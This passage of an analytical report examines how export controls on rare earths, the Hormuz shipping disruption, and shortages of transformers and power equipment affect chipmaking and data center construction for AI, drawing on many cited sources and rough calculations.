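Etching machines use plasma, an electrically charged gas that slowly eats away the inside of the machine as well as the wafer. The eroded parts shed tiny particles that can ruin a chip if they land on the wafer. Toolmakers therefore coat some parts with yttrium oxide or a similar compound, as 王 explains in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (2026), a Chinese news report. The coatings also wear out, so a factory needs replacement parts for as long as it runs.

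Gas turbines and jet engines also need yttrium. Their makers coat the blades with zirconium oxide containing a little yttrium oxide. This ceramic lets the blades work in gas hot enough to melt the metal underneath, and the yttrium keeps the ceramic from cracking as it heats and cools. A yttrium shortage could therefore affect both the machines that make AI chips and the power plants that supply those chips with electricity.

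Scandium matters less for AI because its main use in chips is in the radio filters that let a phone pick out one frequency band. Lampert, Chen and colleagues reported for Reuters in February 2026 that American chipmakers were running low on scandium and waiting longer for Chinese licences. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, told them that stocks would last months rather than years. Some chip processing and packaging also uses scandium, but a shortage would probably affect phones and base stations before AI processors.

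Yttrium is not rare in the ground, but it is hard to separate from the other rare earths in its ore and purify. According to 王, the US Geological Survey estimates that the ore mined in 2025 contained the equivalent of 10,000 to 15,000 tons of yttrium oxide. China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, including yttrium, so even ore from Myanmar goes there for processing.

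### A 95% fall in shipments

China exported 17 tons of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months after the controls began, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before, according to Lampert and colleagues. By February 2026 the price was about 69 times what it had been a year earlier. Shipments recovered to about 60 tons in March, but there were none in May or June. 王 reports that even some Chinese suppliers with licences held back because they feared that a customer would resell the material to a restricted buyer.

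The AI industry could easily afford yttrium at the high price charged outside China, because the United States imports so little of it. But it could not buy yttrium that China had not shipped. On November 17, 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and about $9 in China, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). *A new rare earth crisis is brewing as yttrium shortages spread*, by Jackson, Lampert and colleagues, puts American imports of yttrium products in 2024 at about 470 tons. At the November price in North America, that amount would cost roughly $780 million, less than 0.1% of what the United States spends each year on data centers and their equipment.

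Companies that make protective coatings ran short first. Executives at two North American firms told Reuters that they had paused production. One firm was also turning away smaller and foreign customers to save material for larger ones, including engine makers. Another company in the coating supply chain ran out and stopped selling products that contain yttrium oxide.

Japan had an even larger shock in 2026, after a political dispute over Taiwan led China to tighten its controls further. In the first nine months of the year, China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tons to 18. Japan's total imports fell by only about 70%, to 294 tons, because its companies bought more from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. Some of what they bought from those countries probably came from China originally. Ramón Barua, who runs the mining company Aclara, thinks that much of the yttrium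 on sale outside China left the country before the controls.

The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku turns yttrium into coating material for chipmaking tools. It had planned to buy the metal in China, process it in Fukuoka and sell the coating material to Chinese toolmakers, and it opened a sales office in Shenyang in April. By August its president said the company had nothing to spare for export to China and might have to close the office.

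None of this had visibly reduced the output of chips or engines. Reuters found no lost output in February. 吳 (2026) reported in *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* that the memory maker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI had said in November that shortages had not stopped production. GE Vernova, one of the three large makers of gas turbines, said in late 2025 that it had enough yttrium for the rest of the year and part of the next. Kearney and Jackson (2025) reported in *GE Vernova working with US government to boost stocks of yttrium* that the company was also studying substitutes, some of which would cost more or perform worse.

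These reassurances are mainly evidence about stockpiles. Yttrium passes from a refiner to a coating company, a parts maker, a toolmaker and finally a chip plant, and each may hold some months' supply, so a shortage reaches the chip plant last. Japanese officials and trading executives warned in October that yttrium shortages could disrupt chip, car and defense production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's economy minister denied this, but the government keeps the size of its rare-metal reserves secret, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Chip plants have gotten through about a year and a half of severe shortage since April 2025, but that is weaker evidence that they could get through three years.

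### Why new yttrium takes years to arrive

A price 185 times as high as China's has attracted new producers, but slowly. Paul Wong and Jacob White of the investment company Sprott explain the delay in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* A refinery borrows years before it sells anything, and China could bring the price back down by issuing more licences. Lenders therefore care little about today's price and want a long contract with a guaranteed minimum price.

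ReElement Technologies, in Indiana, told Reuters in 2025 that it would be making yttrium oxide at a rate of 400 tons a year by March 2026. That would have nearly replaced American imports. The price in November suggests that much less had reached the market by then. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide that month from a demonstration plant in Colorado. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia in 2028, and Solvay of France expects the first raw material for its own plant to arrive from Brazil that year. If those dates hold, large supplies from outside China will arrive about three years after the controls began.

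### Gallium, germanium and the controls still in force

Gallium goes into power electronics and the lasers that send data through optical cables. Germanium lets infrared light through, so it is useful for the lenses and windows of some lasers. China banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban a year later. Buyers in other countries still need licences under rules from 2023. 王 reports that gallium costs about 12 times as much abroad as in China.

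Germanium is the clearest case so far of export controls on a mineral reducing the output of chipmaking equipment. A South Korean report of December 1, 2026, *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026), described a shortage of germanium-based parts that was disrupting the production of laser tools for chip plants. Existing chip plants could keep running without new laser tools, but toolmakers were already struggling to keep up with orders, so further delays could slow the opening of new plants. *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes tungsten, which chipmakers use for some of the connections inside a chip, as another weak point.

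| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for yttrium, scandium and five other rare earths | In force since April 2025 |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign-made goods that contain Chinese ones | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on exports of goods with military uses to the US military | In force |
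| Limits on exports of such goods to Japan's military and listed companies | Introduced in January and February 2026 |

The trade truce did not end China's rare-earth controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the truce never covered the April 2025 licences, which caused the yttrium shortage. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the January 27 date for gallium and germanium, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on American military buyers remains.

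China's suspended rule on foreign-made goods could do more damage than any rule now in force. IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) explains that it would apply to products in which certain Chinese materials make up more than 0.1% of the value. A $200 million chipmaking machine would pass that threshold if it contained more than $200,000 of these materials. Its maker would then need a licence from China to sell it to a customer in a third country. China could refuse or delay such licences even if it kept selling the raw materials.

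### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war in the Gulf disrupted gas shipments more than oil shipments. Ships carry natural gas chilled to a liquid (LNG). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have about a fifth of the world's LNG export capacity, and all of it depends on the Strait of Hormuz, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Disruption Shifts LNG Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). Saudi Arabia could send some of its oil through a pipeline to the Red Sea instead. *Why LNG is Falling Harder Than Oil in Hormuz* (Sassi, 2026) reports that between late 2025 and mid-2026, traffic through the strait fell by 77% for oil and 92% for LNG. No LNG tankers crossed in late August.

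A ceasefire in April and an American-Iranian accord in June briefly revived shipping traffic, but the truce collapsed in early July, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure news* (2026). Attacks had also damaged Qatar's main gas complex, removing about 17% of the country's LNG capacity, or roughly 3% of the world's, for three to five years. That capacity will be missing even if shipping fully resumes.

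LNG traffic partly recovered in the autumn. Thirty-one loaded tankers left the Gulf in October, the most in any month since the war began, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hormuz LNG Traffic Hits Highest in October since Iran War Began* (2026). That was about a third of normal. The Gulf's usual fifth of world LNG trade would fill about 85 to 90 tankers a month, assuming world trade of about 420 million tons a year and 80,000 tons a ship. The war was still disrupting supply in early December, and the trading company Vitol expected buyers to pay extra for the risk long afterwards, according to gCaptain's *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (2026).

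Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30–40% of their electricity from gas, while mainland China gets only 3%. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at full capacity before the war. Foreign buyers therefore couldn't bid gas away from American power stations, and the American gas price stayed steady while prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

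### Epoch AI's prediction

In April 2026, about six weeks into the war, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted that even many more months of closure would probably not interrupt AI chip production. It argued that chipmakers earn so much from each unit of energy or helium that they can outbid almost any other buyer.

TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price of NT$3.81 (about 11 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, its bill would have been about $3 billion, slightly over 3% of its revenue of about $90 billion. Epoch AI puts the share at under 3%, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. If the price of electricity had risen by the full 70% that gas did, the extra cost would have been a little over 2% of revenue.

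TSMC keeps about half of its revenue as operating profit. Electricity would have to cost about 16 times as much to wipe out that profit if TSMC passed none of the increase on. It could probably pass much of the increase on to customers such as Nvidia. If Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 at a 75% gross margin, it pays its suppliers $10,000. If that payment doubled, Nvidia would still make a gross profit of $20,000.

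Existing data centers can also absorb higher electricity prices. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rents for more than $15,000 a year. Higher costs are a greater threat to planned data centers, because developers can still cancel them. Epoch AI thought that a 10–20% increase in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia, although the United States might eventually host them instead.

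Chip plants use helium, which has no practical substitute, to cool wafers and as an inert gas. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, most of it from Qatar, which extracts it while processing natural gas. Epoch AI cites an estimate that chipmaking accounts for 24% of world demand. If supply fell by a third and chipmakers used as much as usual, other users would have to cut their combined consumption by about 43%. Some could recycle helium or do without it, but others, such as hospitals with MRI scanners, need it badly. Epoch AI still expected chipmakers to get enough, because experts interviewed by The New York Times thought chipmakers would outbid other users.

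### What had happened by late 2026

The prediction held for chip plants. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that about 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing, but Sophia Hayes, a chemist it interviewed, had not heard of any plant shutting down. Her account alone would be weak evidence, but TSMC also made a record profit in the third quarter and stressed to investors that it was constrained by a shortage of tools. Leading-edge production grew throughout the closure, which rules out a serious interruption but not a loss of one or two percent.

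Taiwan's plants kept running despite their heavy reliance on Qatar. Hsiao (2026) found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan took nearly 88% of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. By July 2026, Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, the United States had become the leading source for all three. South Korea had said in the spring that its reserves would last through June. Its chipmakers were still operating months later, so they must have found new supplies as well as drawing on reserves.

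Smaller companies had more trouble. Polar Semiconductor, an American maker of older types of chips, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. Having three suppliers helped it. Asian chipmakers would also benefit from more varied supply, because they have replaced dependence on Qatar with dependence on the United States, a danger Wang (2026) points out in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. St. John (2026) reported in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that the US government added helium to its list of critical materials in October. The listing shows that the government now sees helium as a strategic good, though it does not restrict exports.

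Paying more could not protect data centers in the Gulf from Iranian attacks. By April, Iran had struck Oracle and Amazon data centers, and the strikes on Amazon's had disrupted its services. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI. The site's first gigawatt could run about 500,000 new AI chips. Epoch AI rated the risk to Gulf data centers as medium to high, but doubted that the region would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI capacity. Attacks on shipping continued into November, so companies choosing where to build still had good reason to avoid the Gulf.

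Epoch AI was more worried about Gulf investment in AI, which it estimated at tens of billions of dollars a year. That is a small part of a worldwide total that may soon exceed $1 trillion. American spending on data centers kept growing through the third quarter despite any loss of Gulf money.

High profits let chip plants bid for supplies, but other things also helped keep them supplied. Stocks covered the first months, new American LNG terminals opened, and Taiwan's government said that a "major" gas producer had promised to meet its needs. The evidence shows that bidding and this help together can, for at least eight months, replace a third of the supply of a gas that has no substitute. How much each contributed is unknown.

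### When paying more stops working

If chipmakers can always outbid other buyers, they can get as much of an input as they normally use until the total supply falls below that amount. Chipmakers normally use 24% of the world's helium, so the world could lose about three quarters of its supply before they had to cut back. This assumes that someone still has the input, is allowed to sell it and can deliver it.

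When China's export licensing began in the spring of 2025, exports of rare-earth magnets fell sharply, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or temporarily closed factories, according to the IEA. The magnets are a tiny part of the cost of a car, so a carmaker would gladly have paid ten times the price to keep a factory open, but carmakers had small stocks and too few magnets were for sale. Chipmakers earn much higher margins than carmakers, but a chip plant would be in the same position if no one outside China had yttrium left.

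Governments can also decide who gets an input, regardless of price. Hsiao (2026) reported in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* that China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10, 2026, to protect its own users. Foreign chipmakers could not get that gas by outbidding Chinese buyers. China similarly controls who gets rare earths through export licences. Large companies have used political influence instead of money to deal with this, but a small coating company has no comparable way to get help. 王 writes that one big American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month for lack of Chinese licences until the White House raised the matter with Beijing. Japan asked American officials and companies to press China on its behalf.

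Rationing could equally favor chipmakers. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses before their chip plants. But Taiwan already charges households less for power than it charges industry, and a government might find it hard to leave homes and hospitals without power for weeks to keep exports going.

Blocked shipping is the most serious threat to Taiwan's electricity supply. In the Hormuz crisis, Taiwan lost its Gulf suppliers but could still receive gas from Australia and the United States. Qatar had provided roughly 30% of its gas, so the direct loss was around 12% of its electricity. A blockade of the island would cut off every supplier. Taiwan stores only about 11 days of LNG, and imported gas and coal generate about four fifths of its power. If both ran out, TSMC's normal consumption would take at least 40% of the remaining electricity. Much of that electricity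 would come from solar and wind, which could not supply a chip plant around the clock.

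## Building power supply without imported equipment

Unlike a country that can't import fuel, one that can't import transformers or turbines can still run its existing power stations. But it struggles to build new ones or connect new data centers until it finds another supplier. The United States was short of some of this equipment in 2026 even though trade was fairly open, and Chinese factories were making up part of the shortage.

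### What a one-gigawatt campus needs

A data center campus that uses one gigawatt, enough for about 500,000 new AI chips or a million American homes, usually receives it from the grid at several hundred thousand volts. Large transformers at the edge of the site lower the voltage, and switchgear divides the power among the buildings and disconnects a circuit when something fails. Smaller transformers beside each building then lower the voltage to the few hundred volts that server equipment uses.

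Batteries keep the servers running while backup generators start. They can also smooth the swings in demand during a training run, when thousands of chips alternate in unison between calculating and waiting for data. Analysts quoted by S&P Global (2026) call these swings "volatile, spiky load profiles".

If each main transformer carries 250 megawatts, four can supply the campus, and spares bring the total to six or eight. A campus with its own power plant also needs step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of the generators' output.

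| Equipment | Amount for one gigawatt | Main makers | Lead time | US dependence on imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Three gas turbines of about 400 MW, for example | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | 3–4 years or more | Some turbines, most solar cells |
| Large transformers | 6–8 | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, HD Hyundai Electric | 2.5–3 years, sometimes 5 | About 80% |
| Smaller transformers | 400–500 | Eaton, Prolec, Hitachi Energy | 40–65 weeks | About 50% |
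| Switchgear | Hundreds of cabinets | Eaton, Schneider, Siemens, ABB | 44–80 weeks | Heavy, mostly on Mexico |
| Batteries | About 0.2 GWh for ten minutes of backup | CATL, BYD, LG, Tesla | Months | About two thirds of lithium-ion cells |
| Cables | Hundreds of kilometers | Prysmian, Nexans, Southwire | Months to over a year | Moderate |

The amounts, and the entries for cables, are rough estimates. The import shares for transformers come from Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits*, which also estimated that American supply of large transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives an average wait of 44 weeks for switchgear. The law firm Foley & Lardner cites a building contractor's more recent range of 52 to 80 weeks.

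Large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in 2025, according to Foley & Lardner. That is about 30 months, the top of the 24-to-30-month range that news reports give for the period before 2020. Those reports often say the wait is now five years, but that is the longest wait. Step-up transformers took longer than the 2025 average, at 144 weeks, and by August 2026 their average was over three years, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*.

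Manufacturers can't expand transformer production quickly because they design most large transformers to order and build them largely by hand. The cores need a special electrical steel, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American company that produces it. A delay in getting small parts can also hold up a whole transformer. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that suppliers were quoting delivery times of three to five years for one component of the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage.

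New American factories will help from 2027. Siemens Energy's plant in North Carolina should start production early that year and eventually make 57 large transformers a year, enough for seven to nine one-gigawatt campuses if it sold to nobody else. Hitachi Energy plans to open a larger plant in Virginia in 2028. Even so, a Johns Hopkins University study projects a transformer shortfall of nearly 15% by 2030 if electricity demand grows fast, and shortages of up to 30% in other grid equipment (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Data centers would cause up to two thirds of the shortages.

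### How much of it is Chinese

American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. China also supplied over 40% of US battery imports and close to 30% of imports in some categories of transformers and switchgear. These figures come from an April 2026 Bloomberg story, which Tom's Hardware summarizes in *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*.

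Dependence on Chinese transformers looks much smaller when measured by value. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* puts China's share of transformer imports at 10% in 2025, down from 27% in 2020. The 2025 imports from China were worth $3.6 billion, in a customs category that also includes power supplies for electronics. Even if all of that had been spent on the 8,000 high-power units, they would have averaged only $450,000 each. A main transformer for a one-gigawatt campus costs several million dollars, so most of the 8,000 were probably much smaller.

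Mexico supplies 34% of American transformer imports by value and 40% of switchgear imports, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). Mexico does not seem to be simply re-exporting Chinese switchgear, because it sold the United States about 90 times as much switchgear as it bought from China.

Vietnam is a more doubtful case. Between 2020 and 2025, Chinese transformer exports to Vietnam and Vietnamese transformer exports to the United States each grew by about $1.5 billion. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, sees this as a sign that Chinese products are reaching the United States through Vietnam. Some probably are, but Vietnam is also expanding its own grid and must have kept some of the equipment.

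Some data center companies also buy Chinese equipment directly, though few admit it. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. Without such suppliers, buyers could still order from South Korean, Mexican and European factories, but they would wait longer.

Batteries would be harder to replace. China supplied 59% of American lithium-ion battery imports by value in 2025. Bloomberg's figure is lower, possibly because it covers other types of battery or a different period. Most large storage batteries use lithium iron phosphate in their positive electrodes, and China makes 99% of the world's supply. American factories had capacity for about 20 GWh of cells, but those making lithium iron phosphate cells still needed the Chinese material.

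South Korean companies could supply batteries based on nickel and manganese instead. The phosphate type is about 35% cheaper to make, so switching would raise production costs by roughly 54%. China would also remain in the supply chain, because it refines 68% of the world's nickel and about 90% of the world's battery-grade graphite.

A data center with a firm grid connection could manage without Chinese lithium batteries. It needs only minutes of battery backup, and most American backup systems still use lead-acid batteries. However, these contain antimony, which China has also restricted. Losing Chinese batteries would mainly hurt campuses that run on solar power, or that get a grid connection sooner by promising to use their own batteries when demand peaks.

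### Ways to generate another gigawatt

In a two-bloc split, the US-aligned countries would keep all three dominant makers of large gas turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. A long interruption in Chinese yttrium supplies could still slow their production, but the existing queue for equipment is a bigger obstacle. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova has sold its main equipment lines three to four years ahead, and the consulting firm Deloitte does not expect gas plants without contracted equipment to be available until the 2030s. If a split cut buyers off from Chinese batteries and solar panels, more of them would join the queue.

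Solar power with batteries is much faster to build, and Deloitte says it can keep pace with the construction of a data center, which takes one to two years. A campus that draws a steady gigawatt uses 24 GWh a day. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so four gigawatts of panels would be just enough, and losses and cloudy days raise that to about five. If the batteries have to power the campus for 16 hours a day, they must hold 16 GWh, or 18 to 19 GWh with losses and some reserve.

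A project in Abu Dhabi uses almost exactly these amounts. The state-owned company Masdar is building 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply one gigawatt around the clock, for about $6 billion. It chose Chinese suppliers for both. An American developer would probably pay around $10 billion for the same system, because of tariffs and higher construction costs.

Such a project would be very hard to repeat without China. The 19 GWh is nearly a year's output from the American cell factories described above. It is also almost as much as the 20 GWh the whole country installed in the second quarter of 2026, according to SEIA's *Energy Storage Market Outlook Q3 2026* (2026). China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and an even larger share of the silicon wafers inside them. American factories can assemble more than 50 GW of panels a year but make far fewer of the solar cells. First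 Solar, an American company, avoids silicon by using cadmium telluride, though China controls exports of tellurium too.

Nuclear power can't add much in the United States before the mid-2030s under any scenario. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than ten years to build and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW of capacity. China builds reactors in five to seven years for perhaps a fifth of that cost per gigawatt.

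Fuel is a more immediate concern for existing reactors. Russia has about 40% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity and has recently supplied between a fifth and a quarter of the enriched uranium that American reactors use. A 2024 law bans these imports but allows waivers until the end of 2027, so American utilities have to find other suppliers even without a split. Most reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, which gives European and American enrichment plants some time to expand. Some newer reactor designs need more highly enriched fuel, and Russia has been the only country selling it on a commercial scale.

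Developers who need power quickly can also generate it on site with small gas turbines, gas engines or fuel cells. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it. Caterpillar (United States), Wärtsilä (Finland) and Jenbacher (Austria) make suitable engines, and the American company Bloom Energy leads in fuel cells. None of these suppliers is Chinese, although fuel cells of Bloom's type use ceramics that contain scandium or yttrium.

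On-site power has its own delays, and replacing the generating equipment doesn't always remove them. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in New Mexico around two sets of gas turbines, but the state questioned the emission limits in their application. In April 2026 Oracle switched to Bloom fuel cells, which pollute less but still needed a new gas pipeline. When the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, federal regulators opened a longer review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for the site's first power to 2029.

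The energy news site Latitude Media reported in July 2026 that BloombergNEF, a research company, had counted 124 GW of announced on-site gas plants for American data centers, but only a small share was under construction. The only fully off-grid data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which opened in record time partly by using dozens of gas generators without permits.

| Source of one steady gigawatt | Time from order to power | Approximate cost | Main foreign dependence after a two-bloc split |
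|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 4–7 years; 2–3 with turbines already on order | $2–3 billion | Germany and Japan |
| Solar with batteries | 1–3 years | $6 billion with cheap Chinese equipment, about $10 billion in the United States | Little supply outside China |
| Nuclear | Over 10 years in the United States | $10–16 billion | Enriched uranium from Europe |
| On-site engines and small turbines | 1–3 years | $1.5–2.5 billion | Europe |
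| Fuel cells | 1–2 years | $3–5 billion | Scandium or yttrium |

Most of these costs and times are rough estimates. They exclude fuel, which makes gas look cheaper than it is over a plant's life.

### The claim that half of data centers would be late

In April 2026, many news outlets reported that 30–50% of the data centers planned in the United States for that year would be delayed or canceled. The estimate came from the research company Sightline Climate and originally referred to the whole world. Wang (2026) explains in *Data center outlook* how the company reached it. Sightline's database covered 777 large data centers announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction. Since building usually takes 12 to 18 months, much of the other 11 GW seemed unlikely to open on time.

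If none of that 11 GW opened in 2026, 69% of the capacity would be late. Sightline Climate chose a lower range, 30–50%, because 26% of planned capacity had slipped the year before and developers had quietly postponed another 10% of projects. The range is therefore a judgment informed by past delays, not the result of a detailed model. It is mostly about delays rather than cancellations. Latitude Media reported that the company had found only nine canceled projects in its database.

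Bloomberg applied the warning to the roughly 12 GW due in the United States. Other outlets then applied the global percentages to American data centers, as TechSpot did, or wrote as if the delays had already happened. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same range from a company called Currence. The underlying numbers were identical, so the article added no new evidence.

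Even if the estimate was right, data center construction was still growing. If half of the 16 GW opened on time, the world would gain 8 GW. Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 GW in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

That count was also too low. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that the United States alone completed 8.5 GW in 2025, up from 6.4 GW in 2024. The report uses data on individual sites, including permits and satellite images. Knuhtsen and colleagues likewise object that two large technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Their own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented sites. Both they and Sightline Climate sell their forecasts.

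Goldman Sachs's estimate of the share of projects that run late, though, is close to Sightline Climate's. In the past, about 72% of American data centers due within a year opened on time, and Goldman expected that share to fall to roughly 60% for the coming year. Shortages of equipment and labor were the most common reasons for delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues put more of the blame on speculative announcements, inexperienced developers and local opposition. These explanations overlap, because an inexperienced developer is more likely to order its transformers too late.

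The United States completed a modest 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expected 11.5 GW more by December. That would bring the year's total to about 13.7 GW, 61% more than in 2025, but would require an average of 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter. At the first-quarter pace, the total would be 8.8 GW, hardly more than in 2025. At the end of September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) still described a boom, with shortages and local opposition threatening even well-funded projects.

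The outlook for 2027 is similar. One research company expected about 37 GW to open in the United States, but land clearing had not begun for more than half of it by August. Another, SynMax, expected completions in the low 20s of gigawatts, according to Business Report. That would be far behind schedule but still more than twice the 2025 total.

### Are chips or power scarcer?

A company willing to pay enough can usually get power sooner. At the rental price given earlier, the 730,000 H100s that one gigawatt can run would bring in about $11 billion a year. Solar panels and batteries might cost $7–8 billion more than a gas plant of the same steady output. If choosing solar let a developer open a year earlier, the extra revenue would exceed that difference, though the developer would still have to pay its other costs. Transformers, switchgear and similar equipment make up less than 10% of a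 data center's cost, so even doubling their prices would rarely stop a project.

TSMC's chief executive, Wei, directly supported this view in January 2026. He said he had asked his customers' customers, the large cloud companies, about electricity. They told him they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", as Stratechery quotes him. He said he had also checked the supply of turbines, cooling systems and server racks and found no problem.

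This evidence is useful but one-sided. Companies that want more chips from TSMC have good reason to tell Wei that chips are the problem, and he was explaining to investors why he planned to spend over $50 billion on new capacity. His account also covers only the largest buyers. BloombergNEF reached the opposite conclusion in July. It found that more than enough chip production was on the way to meet data center demand, but that delays in connecting to the grid remained a major problem.

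A rough calculation suggests that the two limits are close together. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. That is about 10 million of Nvidia's 1,000-watt Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.3 H100s. At 500 chips per megawatt, they need 20 GW. If 72% of them go to the United States, in line with its past share, they need about 14 GW there. Goldman Sachs expected 13.7 GW of new American data centers of all kinds.

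Google's and Amazon's chips would add to the demand for power, but newer chips do more work per watt, and some replace older ones in existing buildings. The estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction. Still, it helps explain why a cloud company that secured land and power in 2020 is waiting for chips, while a newer competitor may have chips on order but no data center with the power to run them.

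Paying more also helps individual buyers more than it helps buyers as a group. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe buyers paying 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue for on-site power equipment. These payments determine who gets the next turbine, but they don't increase the number of turbines until factories expand, which takes two to three years. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Newsweek that utilities now have to outbid data center developers for transformers and pass the cost on to households.

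### What each economy adds in a year

China adds about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States. It added 543 GW in 2025, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, its largest increase since 2002, according to the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency.

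A gigawatt of solar panels produces far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas or nuclear plants, and batteries produce none. The last column therefore estimates the average output of each year's new plants.

| Economy | Capacity added in 2025 | Main sources | Approximate average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 543 GW | Solar, wind, coal | 115 GW |
| United States | 53 GW | Solar, batteries | 12 GW |
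| European Union | About 80 GW | Solar, wind | 12 GW |
| Gulf states | Roughly 10 GW | Solar, gas | 3–5 GW |
| Japan | 5–8 GW | Solar | 1–2 GW |
| South Korea | 4–6 GW | Solar, some gas and nuclear | 1–2 GW |

The figures for the last four economies are approximate, and none of the totals subtracts old plants that closed.

China's additions are also large relative to its needs. Its electricity use has been growing by about 5% a year. Meeting that growth takes roughly 60 GW of average output, and the new plants could supply almost twice that. Coal and other thermal capacity also grew 6% in 2025, to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). China can move much of this power to where it needs it. S&P Global counts 46 ultra-high-voltage lines, four of which opened in 2025, that together can carry 370 GW between provinces.

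Electricity is unlikely to limit Chinese AI. Huawei's chips for 2026 have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. They would need 1.2 GW if they were as efficient as Nvidia's. Even if they needed three times as much, they would use about 3% of the average power output China added in a single year.

American developers plan to add 86 GW of capacity in 2026, but they seldom complete everything they plan. EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* lists 64 GW of planned additions for 2025, and developers completed 83% of that. The 2026 plan is 51% solar, 28% batteries and 14% wind, and most of the remaining 6 GW is gas. The full 86 GW would produce about 19 GW on average, or 16 GW if developers again completed 83%.

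Goldman Sachs expects American data centers' average demand to rise by 10 GW in 2026 and 25 GW in 2027. New plants could cover the first increase but not the second, even if they supplied only data centers. Existing gas plants can make up much of the difference by running for more hours, except on the hottest days, when they already run near their limit. The American power industry plans 237 new plants, 222 of them gas-fired, according to S&P Global, but many of the gas plants don't yet have turbines.

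The speed of grid connections is a separate limit on new data centers. BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of data centers in one year, according to a summary by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. At that rate, American developers would need to build 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035 to meet BloombergNEF's forecast.

### Who could keep adding power

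Under managed trade, all six economies could keep adding power at somewhat higher prices. The other four scenarios would affect them differently. In the table, an input cut-off means that each economy loses the input it would find hardest to do without.

| Economy | Input cut-off | Two-bloc split | Taiwan stoppage | National self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Slower without Chinese batteries | Slower, with more gas | Yes | Much slower for lack of transformers |
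| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
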